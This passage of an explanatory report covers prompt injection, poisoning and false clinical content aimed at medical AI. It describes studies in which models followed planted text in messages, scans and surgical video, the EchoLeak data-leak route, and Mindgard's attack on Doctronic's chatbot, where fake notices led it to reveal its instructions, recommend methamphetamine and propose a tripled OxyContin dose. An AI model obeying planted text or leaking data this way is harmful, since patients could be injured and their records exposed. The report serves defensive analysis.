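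Some attacks are harder to classify as direct or indirect. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds an instruction to any text a visitor copies from it. The visitor then pastes the text into a chatbot without noticing the addition. The instruction arrives in the user's own message, as in a direct attack, but it makes more sense to call the attack indirect because the user is the victim rather than the attacker. It is still as hard to defend against as a direct attack, because a rule that gives the user's words priority over those in documents does not stop it.

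Sources disagree about whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which tries to defeat the model's own safety filters. Under Willison's definition, an attack is an injection only if it joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. The American standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as direct injection in its list of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, linked the two closely in 2023. SC Media reports that by 2025 OWASP had widened its definition of prompt injection and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect injection. A published success rate for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaking attempts.

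Suppose a hospital instructs its prescription agent never to renew opioids, and a patient writes a series of messages that get it to renew one anyway. By Willison's definition this is prompt injection, because the rule came from the hospital's prompt and the patient's text reached the model together with that prompt. It also looks like jailbreaking, since the patient is a user evading a rule. The distinction has some practical use, because the hospital can remove the agent's ability to renew opioids, whereas only the developer can retrain the model's built-in refusals.

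Poisoning changes a model before anyone uses it, whereas injection acts on an unchanged model as it processes its input. The two can cause similar harm. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used both methods to try to make models advise against COVID-19 vaccination, recommend a dangerous pair of drugs and order needless scans, and tested the results on 200 hospital discharge notes. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 88% of patients before either attack, 6% with a malicious addition to its prompt and 20% after training on poisoned examples. It recommended the dangerous drugs for 1% of patients before either attack, 61% with the altered prompt and 60% after poisoning.

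A hospital can undo the first attack by restoring the original prompt, but it would have to notice that a model was poisoned and then replace it. On MedQA exam questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored within about three points of versions that Yang and colleagues trained on clean data.

A document planted in a hospital's guideline library is a prompt injection, because the model is unchanged and the attack ends when a librarian deletes the document. It resembles data poisoning in that it can affect every patient whose case leads the agent to retrieve it, for as long as it stays in the library, and Greshake and colleagues write of "poisoning" such files. If the vendor later trains a model on the same library, the document also becomes poisoned training data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, in the OECD's summary, lists poisoning and the two forms of injection as separate attacks.

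The altered prompt in Yang and colleagues' experiment is an unusual kind of injection because the malicious text occupies the place reserved for trusted instructions. In their scenario, patients or doctors use a model through another company's software, and the attacker controls the hidden instructions that this software adds. Training a model to prioritize those instructions would make this attack more effective.

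### Tampered messages in patient conversations

The best-known medical test of injection through text is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). It simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 scenarios, each with an attack promoting one unsuitable treatment. The mildest was red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. Others were oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a cough or a headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

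Every conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. The model made its main recommendation at turn 4, the patient asked whether it was safe, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. In half the conversations, a program added the attack to the patient's message at turn 3. The added text used details of the patient's case to make the less dangerous treatments seem reasonable, and cited invented studies or guidelines for the most dangerous ones.

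Lee and colleagues ran each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. This produced 216 conversations, 108 of them controls.

| | Unsafe recommendation at turn 4 | Still present at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
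| All attacked conversations | 102 of 108 (94%) | 75 of 108 (69%) |

Only 4 of the 108 control conversations produced an unsafe recommendation at turn 4, so the attack caused most of the failures. How dangerous the treatment was made little difference to the attack's success rate. According to the article's list of scenarios, the attack succeeded in 42 of 45 conversations about treatments that five clinicians had rated extremely harmful, 33 of 36 in the next most harmful group and all 27 in the least harmful group. The article's text swaps the totals for the top two groups. All six failed attacks were on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts and oxycodone for a cough in three of six.

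At turn 6 of the opioid scenarios, the bad advice was still there in 18 of 36 attacked conversations. But 10 of the 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice by then, so the attack explains only part of that result. The ginseng advice persisted more often, and was still there in 41 of 45 conversations after the patient asked about safety.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on three much stronger models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide to the pregnant patient in 5 of 5 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 4 of 5. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs. In the one failed attack, Claude started to follow the planted text, then corrected itself. The results show that the problem isn't limited to small models. However, they cover a single scenario,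 and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about half. Claude 3 Haiku had earlier refused to recommend thalidomide, but because the attack also changed, the results can't show that Claude had become easier to fool.

Lee and colleagues used a threat model (an assumption about what the attacker can reach and alter) in which malicious software, such as a compromised browser extension, changes the patient's message after the patient writes it and before the model receives it. The model therefore receives the planted text as part of the user's message, which it has been trained to follow. A model might well resist the same text in a retrieved document, but the study didn't test that. A browser extension with this much control could usually also change the answer on the patient's screen without involving the model, so for a chatbot, the injection adds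 little to what the attacker could already do.

Prompt injection would probably add more risk if the model could place orders. The experiment didn't test this, since the models had no patient records, retrieval or tools, and no clinician checked their advice. Lee and colleagues expect similar attacks to work through health records and patients' documents. Their results make that plausible, but the 94% success rate is not an estimate of how often a planted line in a referral letter would change an order. In the study, the models' safety training often failed even for drugs with very well-known dangers, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it as the last check.

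The design also makes it unclear which part of an attack changed the models' answers. Invented evidence appeared only in the scenarios with the most dangerous treatments, so the two styles of attack can't be compared fairly. Lee and colleagues didn't separate the effect of an instruction from that of a false study, and false medical claims can mislead a model without any instruction.

### Text hidden in scans and photographs

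Vision-language models can read words in an image, so an attacker can also plant text in a scan. Clinics can't just tell a model to ignore writing in images, because medical images often carry text that matters, such as a measurement or a letter that marks the patient's left side. Many scans also come from other practices, either on a disc the patient brings or through a server, and may pass through several systems before the model receives them.

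The first medical study of this was *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues), published in Nature Communications in February 2025. It tested models from 2024, which newer ones have long since replaced. Clusmann and colleagues collected images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six types of imaging: CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images of the gut, and microscope images of tumour tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short form about it. In the attacks, an added instruction told the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

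They placed this instruction in the written request, in the image itself or in another image that the model saw just before. They also varied how visible it was, with large clear letters, tiny letters or dark grey letters on black that a person would probably overlook. The lesion miss rate is the share of answers that failed to report the cancer:

| Model | Miss rate without injection | Miss rate with injection |
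|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The article reports 594 attacks in total, but its counts for the individual models add up to 509. It defines attack success rate as the rise in the miss rate, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o, so cancers that a model would have missed anyway are subtracted. Lee and colleagues instead counted every unsafe answer as a success and reported the controls separately, so the two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable.

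Hiding the text in tiny or faint letters worked about as well as using large ones on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, however, faint letters cut the miss rate from 69% to 14%, lower than its rate without an attack, most likely because the model couldn't read them. Improving a model's vision could therefore make it more vulnerable to text that people can't see, unless it also gets better at deciding which text to follow. An instruction in the preceding image had less effect than one in the request or the image itself.

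Every type of imaging was vulnerable. The average rise in the miss rate ranged from 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61 for microscope images of tissue. With only three patients per imaging type, these differences are weak evidence of which images are safest. Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defences: reminding the model to act ethically and having a second copy of the model supervise it. Neither helped three of the models, but the reminder cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%.

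All 18 patients had visible disease, so the experiment couldn't test whether an injection makes a model report cancer in a healthy person. Even without an attack, the best model missed one lesion in six, which is too many for a clinic to use it alone to look for cancer. The study did show that a short written instruction could override what a model would otherwise have reported about an image, even when the instruction wasn't visible to a doctor.

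### False labels on surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) extended this work to video. The study tested models on 100 clips, most of them 30 seconds long, from public recordings of keyhole surgery and colonoscopies. Five of the eight tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether a gauze sponge, a needle, a specimen bag, bleeding or a polyp was visible. The other three were to name the stage of the operation, rate the surgeon's skill, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy around a gallbladder clearly enough to cut safely.

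Zhang and colleagues ran four models in February 2026, three times on each clip. In one attack they added a false statement to the written question. In the others they put a small label with the wrong answer in the corner of the video, for the first frame only, the last frame only, the first half or the whole clip. The table shows how often each model answered correctly:

| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | Label in first frame | Label in last frame | Label in first half | Label throughout |
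|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |

With the label on screen throughout, three of the models did worse than random guessing would have done, since half of the clips came with yes-or-no questions. They weren't merely confused by the label but were adopting its answer. Very brief labels also had an effect. A 30-second clip at 25 frames a second has 750 frames, and a label in just one of them took more than 20 points off o4-mini-high's accuracy. (The Qwen figures leave out the 7% of requests that the model declined to answer.)

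Zhang and colleagues tested bleeding detection on ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that didn't. On the clips with bleeding, a label stating that there was none cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On the clips without it, a label reporting bleeding cut Gemini's accuracy from 90% to 67% and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. The researchers also disguised the text as the kind of surgical equipment readout that operating staff see all day. The disguised text harmed o4-mini-high's performance as much as the obvious label did, but had less effect on the other three models. Staff watching the screen therefore can't be relied on to notice an attack.

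Asking the models to reason step by step instead of answering directly raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The models had to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, their descriptions went wrong along with their verdicts, especially the descriptions of flow and amount. This suggests that the label affected the models' account of the scene as well as their conclusion, although a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

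The labels in this study stated a false finding, as though another program had already checked the video. They gave the models no instructions, so they are close to ordinary false content. An operating theatre may well have such a program, and its output would be worth taking into account. But the models wrongly relied on the label over the video when asked what the video showed.

Progress since the oncology study is hard to measure because that study used an explicit instruction, different images and a different measure of error. The two Gemini models offer the fairest comparison because they were tested on the same clips and labels. With the label on screen throughout, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 52 points of accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose tested version came out 16 months later, lost 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes warned that the label didn't match the video. However, in 2024 Clusmann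 and colleagues had to leave Gemini 1.5 out of their attack tests because it refused to interpret radiology images. That refusal was an accidental protection, and it had gone by 2026, when both Gemini models accepted every surgical clip.

Newer models haven't always been harder to steer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. The models in the surgical study were between eight months and two years old when Zhang and colleagues ran them, and much stronger ones are on sale at the end of 2026. A hospital will have to test these newer models to learn how they handle a false label.

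## False clinical content that contains no instruction

Willison hoped for a fix that would give instructions and data separate slots. This would not have stopped the false labels on the surgical videos from affecting the model's output, because those labels contained no instructions. A false blood result would go in the data slot, just as a true one would, and a model that never follows instructions in data would still base its answer on the false result.

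Fabricated clinical content means false findings, studies or recommendations that read like ordinary medical text and contain no instruction to the model. Whether planting it counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Under a broad definition it does, because somebody who adds a false result to a chart to change a prescription has put text in the model's input to change what the model does. But the comparison with SQL injection fails, because the model hasn't treated data as a command. A filter that looks for commands will find none. Some attacks combine instructions with false content, such as the invented studies that Lee and colleagues added to their most dangerous scenarios.

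### One false entry and three ways it could arise

Suppose the patient's file in the invented cardiology clinic also contains the line "Severe allergic reaction to apixaban, 2023". She isn't allergic to apixaban, a common anticoagulant and probably the best one for her given her ulcer. The agent reads the line, rules out apixaban and prepares an order for a different drug.

The line may be an honest mistake. A nurse may have recorded another patient's reaction in the wrong file, and doctors then copied it from note to note. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how an error can be copied this way until it reads as confirmed history. The patient may also be mistaken. Perhaps her face swelled up while she was taking apixaban for a few weeks after a knee operation, and she has told every doctor since that apixaban caused it, when the cause was an antibiotic. Or somebody with a stolen password may have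 added the line to push the clinic towards a competing drug.

The agent reads the same words in each case, so it can't infer the motive from them. The correct order is also the same, so a check before the order goes out doesn't need to establish the motive. The check does depend on the clinic having independent information. Asking the patient would expose the nurse's mistake and the planted line, but not the patient's own mistaken belief.

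Motive does affect which errors occur. A nurse can make a mistake with any patient or drug, while an attacker picks the falsehood that does the most damage, so a hospital can't estimate the harm from planted entries by counting the mistakes in its own records. Motive also determines what the hospital should do afterwards. If an attacker used a stolen password to plant the entry, the hospital should search other patients' files too.

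Pressure on a model often comes from people who mean no harm. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a test with simulated emergency patients, treats patients who push for care that goes against guidelines as a legitimate and normal part of practice. Content can also sway a model even when the motive behind it is declared. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the rate at which the models chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

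### Made-up diseases and tests

In a study published in Communications Medicine in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested how models respond to made-up medical details. Each patient case contained one fabricated disease, symptom or test, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The researchers ran the cases once without guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

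Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports a test of six models using 300 cases. An answer counted as an error if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as real, and as correct if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible mistake or left the detail out. Without the caution, error rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%, although the article gives 53% for the best model, GPT-4o. The caution cut the average error rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, made little difference.

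Models often repeated the false detail and confidently explained the nonexistent condition. If an agent put such an explanation in a draft note, the next reader would have a second passage that seemed to support the false detail.

The one-line caution seems to help for little effort, but these results can't show its drawbacks. Every case contained a made-up detail, and the researchers scored only how models handled it. A model that also doubted half of the genuine findings would have scored just as highly. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a later study, led by Mount Sinai, that found a similar benefit on a different outcome. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and 19 of the 20 improved. The models were answering prepared clinical instructions, so the study did not measure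 harm to patients.

### False advice in discharge notes

Omar and colleagues followed this with a much larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The Lancet's comment, in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

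*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the method most fully. The researchers took real discharge notes from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. They also collected 140 pieces of health misinformation from public forums and wrote a set of simulated cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, so "acceptance" in this study means that a model missed a falsehood it had been asked to find. An agent summarising a chart without that instruction might miss more.

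Models accepted the false content in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts, or 31.7%, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social-media myths. Several models accepted planted advice in one note that a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Someone who follows that advice instead of going to an emergency department could die.

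Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct (quoted in Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). The gap between discharge notes and social media is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the claims also differed in content. The forum myths included rectal garlic, which models have probably seen debunked many times. The recommendations planted in discharge notes were often milder and more obscure, such as dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it, and each sat in an otherwise genuine document. The simulated cases also used clinical language, yet models accepted few of their falsehoods.

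Klang's point has better support from the part of the experiment in which the researchers kept the claims the same but reworded each prompt with ten kinds of faulty reasoning. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%, and most of the others also lowered it or left it much the same. Only two raised it overall: a slippery-slope argument, which predicts that one step will lead to disaster, and an appeal to authority, in which, for example, a user claims to be a senior clinician and endorses the advice. Both increased acceptance of the false discharge advice but made no material difference to acceptance of the social-media myths. A respectable source may therefore increase acceptance of a plausible falsehood much more than of an absurd one.

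Larger models accepted fewer of the falsehoods. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o was the least susceptible. Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a product labelled as medical is better protected.

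### How *MedMisBench* changes a correct answer

*MedMisBench* comes closer to isolating the effect of a false claim, because it compares answers to the same question with and without one added sentence. Zhou and colleagues started with 10,932 questions from five existing medical test sets. For each question, a language model wrote one true sentence supporting the correct answer and one false sentence supporting each wrong answer, for a total of 48,889 false sentences. An earlier filter removed questions for which a falsehood would sound unnatural or might make a wrong answer right.

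There are five kinds of false sentence. Some reverse a relationship or the order of events, and some alter a number in a rule, such as the threshold for treatment. Others change what a symptom or finding means, present an irrelevant detail as important, or invent an exception to a rule. Each sentence is also worded as a neutral statement, a patient's belief, or a claim from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note.

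In the main test, the models saw each question with a single false sentence. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. Most of these switched to the answer that the false sentence supported (45.4% of the originally correct answers), so random switching can't account for much of the effect.

Claims attributed to an authority overturned 69.5% of correct answers and neutral claims 65.2%, but claims attributed to a patient overturned only 18.5%. Invented exceptions (64.1%) and altered thresholds (60.9%) overturned far more correct answers than irrelevant details (20.9%). More reasoning didn't reliably help. It lowered the share of answers overturned by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but raised it from 37.5% to 54.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model.

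Zhou and colleagues then showed the models all the sentences for a question at once, including the true one. Average accuracy recovered to 70.5%, almost its original level, but 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong. These errors barely lowered the average because the true sentence corrected about as many originally wrong answers. The share of correct answers that became wrong stayed below 10% for the stronger commercial models and reached 52.0% for the worst model.

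A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers that models gave under misleading context. In 34 of them (38%), the model had adopted the falsehood and given a wrong answer that could have caused serious harm. That share isn't an estimate of how often serious harm would occur, because about 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% in the main test. Nearly half of the wrong answers reviewed could have seriously harmed a patient, which is the more useful result.

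A false claim can mislead a model without supporting evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared invented clinical evidence with a bare statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the false answer 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% with the bare statement. Its visible answer did not mention the bare statement 87% of the time, and 61% of the answers that left it out had adopted it. A clinician who reads only the answer would often have no sign of what caused it. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* found the opposite in multi-turn conversations, where misleading context usually did more harm than direct suggestions. The two experiments used different models and formats, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

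Leaving something out can mislead a model too. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, 21 models chose between a genuine guideline passage and an altered copy for each of 500 cases. They picked the altered copy 40.6% of the time, not much better than guessing. When the alteration removed a warning, deleted allergy information, ignored a contraindication or gave a wrong dose, they picked it between 54.2% and 61.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Much of this came from the order of the passages, since the models chose the first one in 72.7% of decisions. Still, a guideline with a missing warning may contain no false sentences, in which case a program that checks each statement for accuracy would pass it.

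A search tool can help when the falsehood concerns medicine in general. On the hardest questions in *MedMisBench*, a false sentence overturned 81.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. But a literature search cannot show whether a particular woman is allergic to apixaban. If her file falsely says she is, a good doctor with no other information would also avoid the drug, and would be right to. *MedMisBench* largely has to leave out such falsehoods, because its scoring requires the original answer to remain recognisably correct.

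### Why a clinical tool has to trust the record

An agent that disregarded everything in the file couldn't do its job. In the invented clinic, it would have ignored both the ulcer and the ibuprofen. Relying on other people's opinions also tends to make models more accurate. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a patient's findings over several turns and then the opinions of five clinicians. The models got the diagnosis right more often when more of the clinicians backed the correct one.

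The figures from Linzmayer and Elhadad allow a rough calculation of when trust pays. The weakest of their models answered 47% of questions correctly unaided and 20% with false evidence, but more than 88% with true evidence. If a share *q* of the evidence is false, reading it helps on average as long as

0.88(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q* > 0.47

which holds until about 60% of the evidence is false. A stronger model has less to gain and would reach that point sooner, but few hospital records come anywhere near it. The calculation offers no protection against an attacker, who can make sure that the evidence about one particular patient is false.

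The tests above mostly don't measure the harm an agent does by doubting everything. Suppose 1% of the entries in a record are wrong, and a cautious agent questions 80% of the wrong entries and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 entries, it would raise 8 justified queries and 99 needless ones, which would give staff good reason to stop reading its queries.

Models already trust some sources more than others. When Fang and colleagues attributed the same wrong diagnosis to either experienced clinicians or untrained neighbours, final accuracy was lower with the clinicians in all seven models, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. Part of that gap came from other differences in wording. When they changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also found that a physician's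 wrong answer is more persuasive when the physician appears more senior. Giving some sources more weight is sensible up to a point, but anyone who can write a false entry can also attribute it to a consultant.

Discounting what patients say is no safer, because the ibuprofen appeared only in the patient's message. Models also don't discount patients consistently. A patient who takes part in the conversation can influence a model far more than a sentence attributed to a patient. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a neutral follow-up led MedGemma-27B, a medical model, to give up 1.9% of the diagnoses it had rated most confident. When the patient named a diagnosis, it gave up 31.4%.

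Danielle Bitterman, who leads clinical work on data science and AI at Mass General Brigham, argues in *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* that health care needs far more emphasis on harmlessness, even at the expense of helpfulness. That is a good argument against complying with a plainly false request, but it doesn't settle how an agent should treat an unverified chart entry. If the agent wrongly believes the apixaban allergy, the patient gets a second-best drug, but if it wrongly dismisses the allergy, she could have a life-threatening reaction.

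The risks are reversed for an entry such as "no history of bleeding", where the dangerous mistake is wrongly believing it. It therefore makes more sense to base the amount of checking on the harm a false entry could cause than on a guess about who wrote it and why. An agent could usually act on a warning at once but seek confirmation before relying on a reassurance. This rule has exceptions, because an invented contraindication to all anticoagulants would read like a warning, and acting on it could leave her unprotected against a stroke.

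## From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If the agent in the invented clinic accepts the false apixaban allergy as true, the patient is not yet affected. The agent still has to draft an order based on it, the cardiologist has to sign the order, and a pharmacist has to fill it. Lee, Clusmann, Zhou and their colleagues all measured what models answered, which is only the first of these steps. The later steps depend on what the software lets the agent do and on the people who check its work.

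### Four outcomes of an attack

An attack can make a clinical agent state something false, disclose data, write to a lasting record or carry out an action. One attack can cause several of these at once.

| Outcome | Example | What else has to go wrong before a patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a drug | The patient acts on it before a doctor, pharmacist or relative corrects it |
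| Disclosure of data | An agent sends a patient's history to an outsider | The agent has access to the history and a way to send it out, and no filter blocks the message |
| Entry in a lasting record | An agent puts a false dose in a note | A later reader relies on the note without checking where the dose came from |
| Action | An agent submits a drug order | The software accepts the order, and the people who sign, dispense or take the drug miss the error |

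A wrong action isn't always the most dangerous kind of failure. If a chatbot tells someone at home to treat a bleeding oesophagus with cold milk, the only safeguard may be that person's own doubt, whereas a doctor and a pharmacist usually check a hospital drug order. Once data have leaked, nobody can retrieve them. A false entry in a record may do nothing for years before it misleads somebody.

Because of these safeguards, an attack success rate is a poor estimate of harm. Suppose a planted line changes the agent's draft order in 50% of cases, the cardiologist overlooks 10% of wrong orders, and the pharmacist overlooks 20% of the wrong orders that the cardiologist signs. The share of attacks that end with the patient taking the wrong drug is then

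0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1%. But this uses the cardiologist's ordinary error rate, and the attack may raise it. If the agent copies the false reason into its note, and the cardiologist checks the order against the note instead of the original documents, the order will look right. If the cardiologist then overlooks 60% of wrong orders, 6% of attacks reach the patient.

### Data disclosure from an office agent

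In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs described a flaw they called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI agent built into Microsoft's office programs. As Armitage explains, an attacker only had to send the user an email with planted text in it, and Copilot could then pass the user's private information back to the attacker. The user didn't have to click a link or open an attachment, which is why security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. Armitage describes it as the first one documented on an AI agent. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

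EchoLeak is therefore evidence that the route existed, but not that anyone used it to steal data. It did not involve a medical system, although many hospitals and practices use the same office software. Armitage warns that a successful attack on an agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database. How much an attack could expose depends on the agent's access. An agent with a receptionist's search rights could leak thousands of patient files, while one that can open only the file of the patient named in a letter could leak just that file.

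The cardiologist's signature would not protect against harm here, because the agent in the invented clinic needs it for an order but not for a search.

### The Utah renewal pilot

The best-documented dispute over what an attack on a medical AI system can achieve comes from Utah. On January 6, 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program in the country to give an AI system a legal role in deciding prescription renewals. The system belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online clinic in all 50 states and a public chatbot that gives medical advice. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive certain rules for a limited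 time so that a company can test a product. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox.

Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. A patient confirms that she lives in the state, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and cholesterol. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids, and it must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician.

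The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the state's three planned phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews the prescription soon after it goes out. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Accounts of the second phase differ. Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians will review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

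### What the researchers got the chatbot to do

Three days after the announcement, Mindgard, a London company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, began testing Doctronic's public chatbot. It published the results on March 3 in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. The testers obtained about 60 pages of the chatbot's hidden instructions. They also gave it fake announcements from health authorities, which it accepted as updates to its medical knowledge. It then repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended Covid-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal, and gave instructions for making the drug. Mindgard says it lacks the expertise to judge whether those instructions would work.

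Mindgard calls this a jailbreak, but it was also a direct injection. Like the false guidelines in *MedMisBench*, the announcements were fabricated clinical content, but the testers presented them as changes to the chatbot's own rules.

The most serious result was an opioid recommendation in a summary written for a doctor. Patients who want to see one of Doctronic's doctors must first talk to the chatbot, which summarises the case for the doctor. In one invented announcement, the standard dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, was tripled to 30 mg every 12 hours. A tester then posed as a man with chronic back pain and asked only for the standard dose, and the summary recommended starting him on that tripled dose. This was a proposal for a first prescription, although Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* described it as tripling a patient's prescribed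 dose.

A patient who openly demanded three times the usual dose would probably make a doctor suspicious, but in the summary the dose appeared to be the AI's own recommendation. The doctor may also have little time to question it, because according to the chatbot's instructions, doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking.

The false dose also persisted after the conversation ended, because Doctronic's software saved the summary and added it as medical history to the chatbot's hidden instructions in the same user's later chats. The dose came back without a new attack, even if the user had deleted the original chat. Mindgard did not change the chatbot's underlying knowledge, and nothing in its account suggests that other users' chats were affected.

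Mindgard's testers got the AI to make false statements, reveal the company's instructions and add a note to a lasting record. It disclosed no patient data, but the instructions helped the testers with the rest of the attack. None of this led to an action. The testers requested no prescriptions and didn't interfere with real consultations, so the test can't show what a doctor would have done with the note.

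By Mindgard's account, Doctronic handled the report poorly. Mindgard sent the company its findings on January 23 and two days later received an automated notice that the support request was closed. Mindgard replied on January 27 that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. The company's system closed the request again on January 29.

### What each side's evidence supports

Doctronic did not deny that its chatbot could produce unsafe text. Co-chief executive Matt Pavelle argued in an interview for MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that such text cannot authorise a prescription. He said the Utah system was built differently from the chatbot Mindgard had tested. It takes medicines from the patient's records, renews only existing prescriptions, and checks doses against outside databases. Pavelle added that the chatbot cannot rewrite the rest of the software, add a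 drug to the fixed list or change a dose, so even if a researcher got it to promise a larger dose, the promise would have no effect.

This is a good answer to the OxyContin result. The drug is a controlled substance, so it isn't on the list, and the summary proposed a new prescription, which the Utah system isn't allowed to issue. If ordinary program code compares each request with the list and the existing prescription, no wording in the chat can get OxyContin past that check. Mindgard itself notes that American doctors can't prescribe the drug without seeing the patient in person.

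But the evidence that the checks work this way is mainly the company's own description. The agreement with the state prohibits the same things, but that only shows what the system is supposed to do. An attack test on the refill system itself would be much better evidence, but Mindgard didn't test that system. When MedCity News put the company's objection to Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, he said his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. Mindgard's findings are strong evidence that the public chatbot was easy to manipulate in January 2026. They give some reason to worry about a related product from the same company, but they don't show that anyone could have obtained a wrong prescription through the pilot.

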